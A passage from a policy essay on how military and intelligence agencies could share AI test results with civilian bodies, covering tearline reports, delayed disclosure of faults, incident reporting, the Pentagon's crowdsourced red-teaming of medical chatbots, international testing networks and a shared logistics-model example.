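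NSPM-11's joint red-team exercises with companies have a narrower aim. They are part of a programme to protect leading American AI technology from theft and copying, and participation is voluntary. They might show whether a spy could steal a model, but little about how well it translates text or ranks patients. It is unclear whether the range, the exchanges or the reserve exist yet.

### Tearline reports and delayed release

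Intelligence agencies already have a way to share part of a secret report. In a tearline report, the full text comes first, and a version for readers with lower clearances, or none, follows below a line. The name comes from tearing the page at that line.

Suppose the Army tests its triage program and finds a fault. The full report names the base, the weapon that injured the patients and the exact number of failures. The text below the line might state only that version 4 ranks patients with lung injuries too low if they have no visible wounds, and that staff should ignore low rankings after an explosion. A hospital treating people hurt in a gas explosion could use that advice the same day, but an enemy would learn almost nothing from it.

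The agency that wrote the report decides what goes into the public version. Writing it takes a few extra hours, so the main risks are that officials will not bother or will write something too vague to use. They could reduce both risks by writing the public version alongside the full one and asking a cleared engineer from outside the agency whether a hospital could act on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar when it wrote its list of warning signs for Anthropic.

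Some findings would help an attacker until the supplier has repaired the model. An agency could tell the supplier at once, then other government users, and the public after a fixed period. A fixed period is safer than a promise to publish after the repair, because some faults require retraining and may never be repaired. The agency should have to give reasons to someone outside its management if it wants to extend the period.

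An intelligence agency may also want to keep a fault secret to exploit it in a rival's system. The US government has faced this problem with ordinary software flaws. In 2017 it published the rules under which several agencies, including the Commerce Department, decide together whether to tell the supplier about a flaw. The same group could also handle faults in AI models. It would have to consider that an American bank or hospital may use the same model as the foreign target.

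### Shared incident reports

Users will find faults that every test missed, and a single user may not recognise a pattern. If an army unit, a hospital and an embassy each saw a translation model drop the word "not" once, each might dismiss it as bad luck, but three reports about the same version in a month would justify a warning. The NSA and CAISI's October 2026 guidance on testing incidents is voluntary, so it does not ensure that anyone will send such reports.

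A stronger system for reporting AI errors could be modeled on the one used in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names and publishes the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it. A body that receives AI reports could work the same way. Agencies would send it the model's version, the type of task, the error and any fix, and leave out the place, the unit and the target.

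Even without these details, a sudden series of reports about one rare dialect could reveal where an agency is operating. The receiving body could delay such reports or combine them with others before publishing. Agencies may also hide embarrassing failures, as pilots did before they had protection from punishment. The repository of weapons failures in the Senate's draft defence bill could provide some of the reports if the bill became law.

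### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

The Pentagon has already worked with civilians on a test that needed hardly any secrecy. In autumn 2024, its Chief Digital and AI Office and the non-profit group Humane Intelligence asked military health workers to look for faults in three large language models. Interest in such tools was high. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes a January 2024 inventory of more than 120 AI projects in military medicine.

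More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the military's medical university and the Defense Health Agency volunteered for the pilot. The organisers asked them to summarise clinical notes using the models and to seek medical advice from a chatbot. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), participants wrote realistic requests about fictional patients, so no soldier's records were at risk. The organisers hid the models' names.

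This approach, called crowdsourced red-teaming, has the advantage that a nurse can spot a dangerous summary that an automatic test would accept. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* notes that the office had tried it once before, in a spring 2024 exercise that paid a bounty.

On 2 January 2025 the Pentagon announced more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, or about four per participant. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that they included demographic bias, but gave few other details and would not name the models. The Pentagon did not announce the number of conversations, so the total does not show how often the models failed. It also did not announce how serious the findings were or which model did best.

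Officials planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook so other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. Neither the datasets nor the playbook appears to be public. The department also promised that if it used the models for these tasks, it would follow any risk rules that applied under NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 later replaced.

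There was little reason to keep the detailed results secret. The patients were fictional, the models were popular commercial products, and civilian hospitals do both tasks. The spokesperson said that hiding the models' names prevented bias during the evaluation. That was sensible, but the reason no longer applied once the test ended. A civilian hospital choosing among the same three models could have used the findings. The Pentagon had no duty to share them with anyone outside, and no civilian body was responsible for requesting them. Classification does not seem to have been the obstacle.

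### Cooperation between countries

Most joint testing by governments covers civilian AI. The main group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the governments confirmed the new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego.

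According to the AI Security Institute, the network tested models in joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third exercise on AI agents. Nine members took part in the third, but the institute's list of participants does not include the United States. The exercises mainly improve test methods, and members finished their first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Armed forces could use those methods on their own data, although none belongs to the network.

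NATO has a set of test centres and a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. The NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline, but it is unclear whether NATO has issued the standard. The standard would cover how a team builds and checks a system, so a system could meet it and still perform badly. Under the terms NATO published for the board, project leaders assess their own work, and member countries may ignore the board's tools.

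The test centres belong to a network run by DIANA, NATO's programme for companies whose technology has both military and civilian uses. According to NATO DIANA's *Test Centres*, these companies can test their technology in laboratories, in simulations and at field sites across the alliance, and can apply for money to cover the fees. NATO wants the centres to support AI testing throughout the alliance, but for now their main purpose is to help companies improve and sell their products. An army in one country would not automatically see the results of a drone test at a centre in another.

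A few allies have tested military AI together. In a trial in England in April 2023, Britain, Australia and the United States flew a group of drones that used AI to find and track military targets. They exchanged models and retrained them during the trial. Such tests show that close allies can share models when they want to, but the tests do not involve civilian evaluators.

Two larger diplomatic efforts have produced only statements. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for appropriate and rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life, but nobody checks whether those countries do this.

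The other effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text with 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories endorse robust testing and agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each government free to share nothing. By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 signatories, fewer than the 60 or more countries that supported the 2024 text.

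Neither the United States nor China signed in 2026. An international commission had recommended that the governments also create a network of experts and a permanent forum for dialogue. These would have been the nearest thing to a lasting basis for shared testing. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that the text included neither and suggests states were wary of the cost. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

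### Fear of capture and lack of interest

Some critics fear that closer cooperation would make civilian institutes serve the security agencies, and there is evidence for this. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work when the government gave it a security focus, and the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of similar effects at universities, where a laboratory that accepts classified funding may lose the freedom to publish or work with foreign researchers.

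More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a set of conditions for outside evaluators in September 2026. The conditions were meant for AI companies, but most would work for security agencies too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

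Security agencies could not give an evaluator full editorial control, since it could then publish a secret. They could agree to remove only properly classified facts from its reports, and to let it state that they had removed something. The legislature should also give a civilian institute its own budget. CAISI has a small budget and relies on the goodwill of larger agencies, so it is badly placed to refuse them. While it remains so weak, publishing a common test method is a safer way for it to cooperate than a joint programme, because CAISI would not need another agency's permission or money.

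Conversely, agencies may see little reason to take part in shared testing. They risk leaks, delay and embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to hospitals and banks. Shared testing would help them little with a secret targeting system that nobody else uses, because civilian testers have no experience with it. They have more to gain when the model is commercial. Civilians use such models far more often and will usually find faults first, and an army can benefit from their reports without revealing anything. Even then, agencies will probably share less than they receive unless a law or a budget committee requires them to contribute.

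### One logistics model for an army and a relief agency

Suppose a company sells a model that forecasts how much water, fuel and medicine each depot will need and plans truck routes. An army and a civilian relief agency both buy it, and each has secrets. The army's fuel orders could reveal a coming attack. The relief agency holds lists of refugees and their camps. It may also lose the trust of local people, or endanger its drivers, if it appears to work with an army.

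A civilian institute writes the shared tests, runs those that use public data, and receives the results of the others from each buyer separately, so the two buyers never deal with each other.

| Test | What the buyers can share | What each keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for past floods and earthquakes | Data, method and results | Nothing |
| Routes on an invented map with blocked roads | Data, method and results | Nothing |
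| Forecasts for the buyer's own deliveries | Method and rounded error rate | Delivery records |
| Response to false reports | A general warning and the repair | Enemy tactics and details of attacks on convoys |
| Resistance to hacking | The fault, after the supplier has had time to repair it | Details of the buyer's network |
| Supplies for small or remote villages | Method and results from relief work | Names and locations of vulnerable people |
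| Trials with the buyer's staff | Advice on training | Staff records and operating procedures |

For the first test, the institute uses 500 deliveries from past disasters. In 30 of them, or 6 percent, the model's water forecast is at least a fifth too low. The army applies the same method to 300 of its own convoys and finds the same error in 45, or 15 percent. It keeps the records secret but reports the rate and that the errors happen mainly when demand stays high for more than ten days. The model was trained on data from disasters in which demand peaks early and then falls.

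That sentence helps the relief agency because a long drought has the same pattern as the army's operation, so the agency can add a reserve of water to its drought forecasts before anyone runs short. The army benefits when relief workers discover that the model treats a missing depot report as zero demand. The agency can find this fault in peacetime because it makes hundreds of deliveries a week, while the army might not find it until a war.

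The test of false reports is harder to share because the army's scenarios depend on what it knows about the enemy. The army wants to know whether an enemy could draw a convoy into an ambush by sending a fake request for fuel. The relief agency needs the results too, because armed groups also rob relief convoys. A tearline report could warn that the model changes a route because of a single unconfirmed message, without describing the army's scenarios. The relief agency could then require a phone call before any driver changes route.

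Both buyers would still have to run their own tests before using a model that passed the shared ones. The army has to test it on its own roads and against its own enemies, and the relief agency has to check that small villages get their share. The shared results are comparable only while both buyers have the same version. If the army is American, material changes to its copy need government approval under NSPM-11, so the relief agency may have version 6 while the army still uses version 4. Every shared result should therefore include the version number, and the institute should keep the old tests available as long as anyone uses the old version.

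The company could pay for the public tests, since it needs them to sell the model, and each buyer would pay for its own tests. The institute would need a few staff to maintain the tests and pass on warnings. It would have no power to stop the army from using a model that had failed. The relief agency could at least read the public results before signing a contract.
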